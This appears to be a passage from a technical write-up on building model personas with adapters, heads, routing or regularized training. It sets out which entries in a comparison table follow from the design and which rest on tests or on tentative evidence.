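The entries in the column on what stays shared follow from how each system works. How each system works also means that separate adapters don't interfere with each other and that a fix in one adapter or head can't affect another. These claims don't depend on the size of the model, but they assume that training leaves the shared weights frozen.

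Whether a persona keeps the base's skills and safety has to be tested. The tests of warmth, role-play and opposing rewards support the warnings in the table, though most used small models and none used a commercial preset. For regularized training, the entry on leaks comes from the earlier experiments with persona prompts. The entry on skills is more tentative because the accuracy gains in those experiments were no larger than the variation between runs. The need to update the reference answers follows from the method itself.

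The adapter sizes and serving speeds were measured on systems serving many customers or tasks, not seven presets. The size of a head comes from simple arithmetic. For routing and heads, the ways interference could occur follow from the design, but how much interference is likely is a guess based on toy calculations, tests with different subjects and experience with recommender systems.
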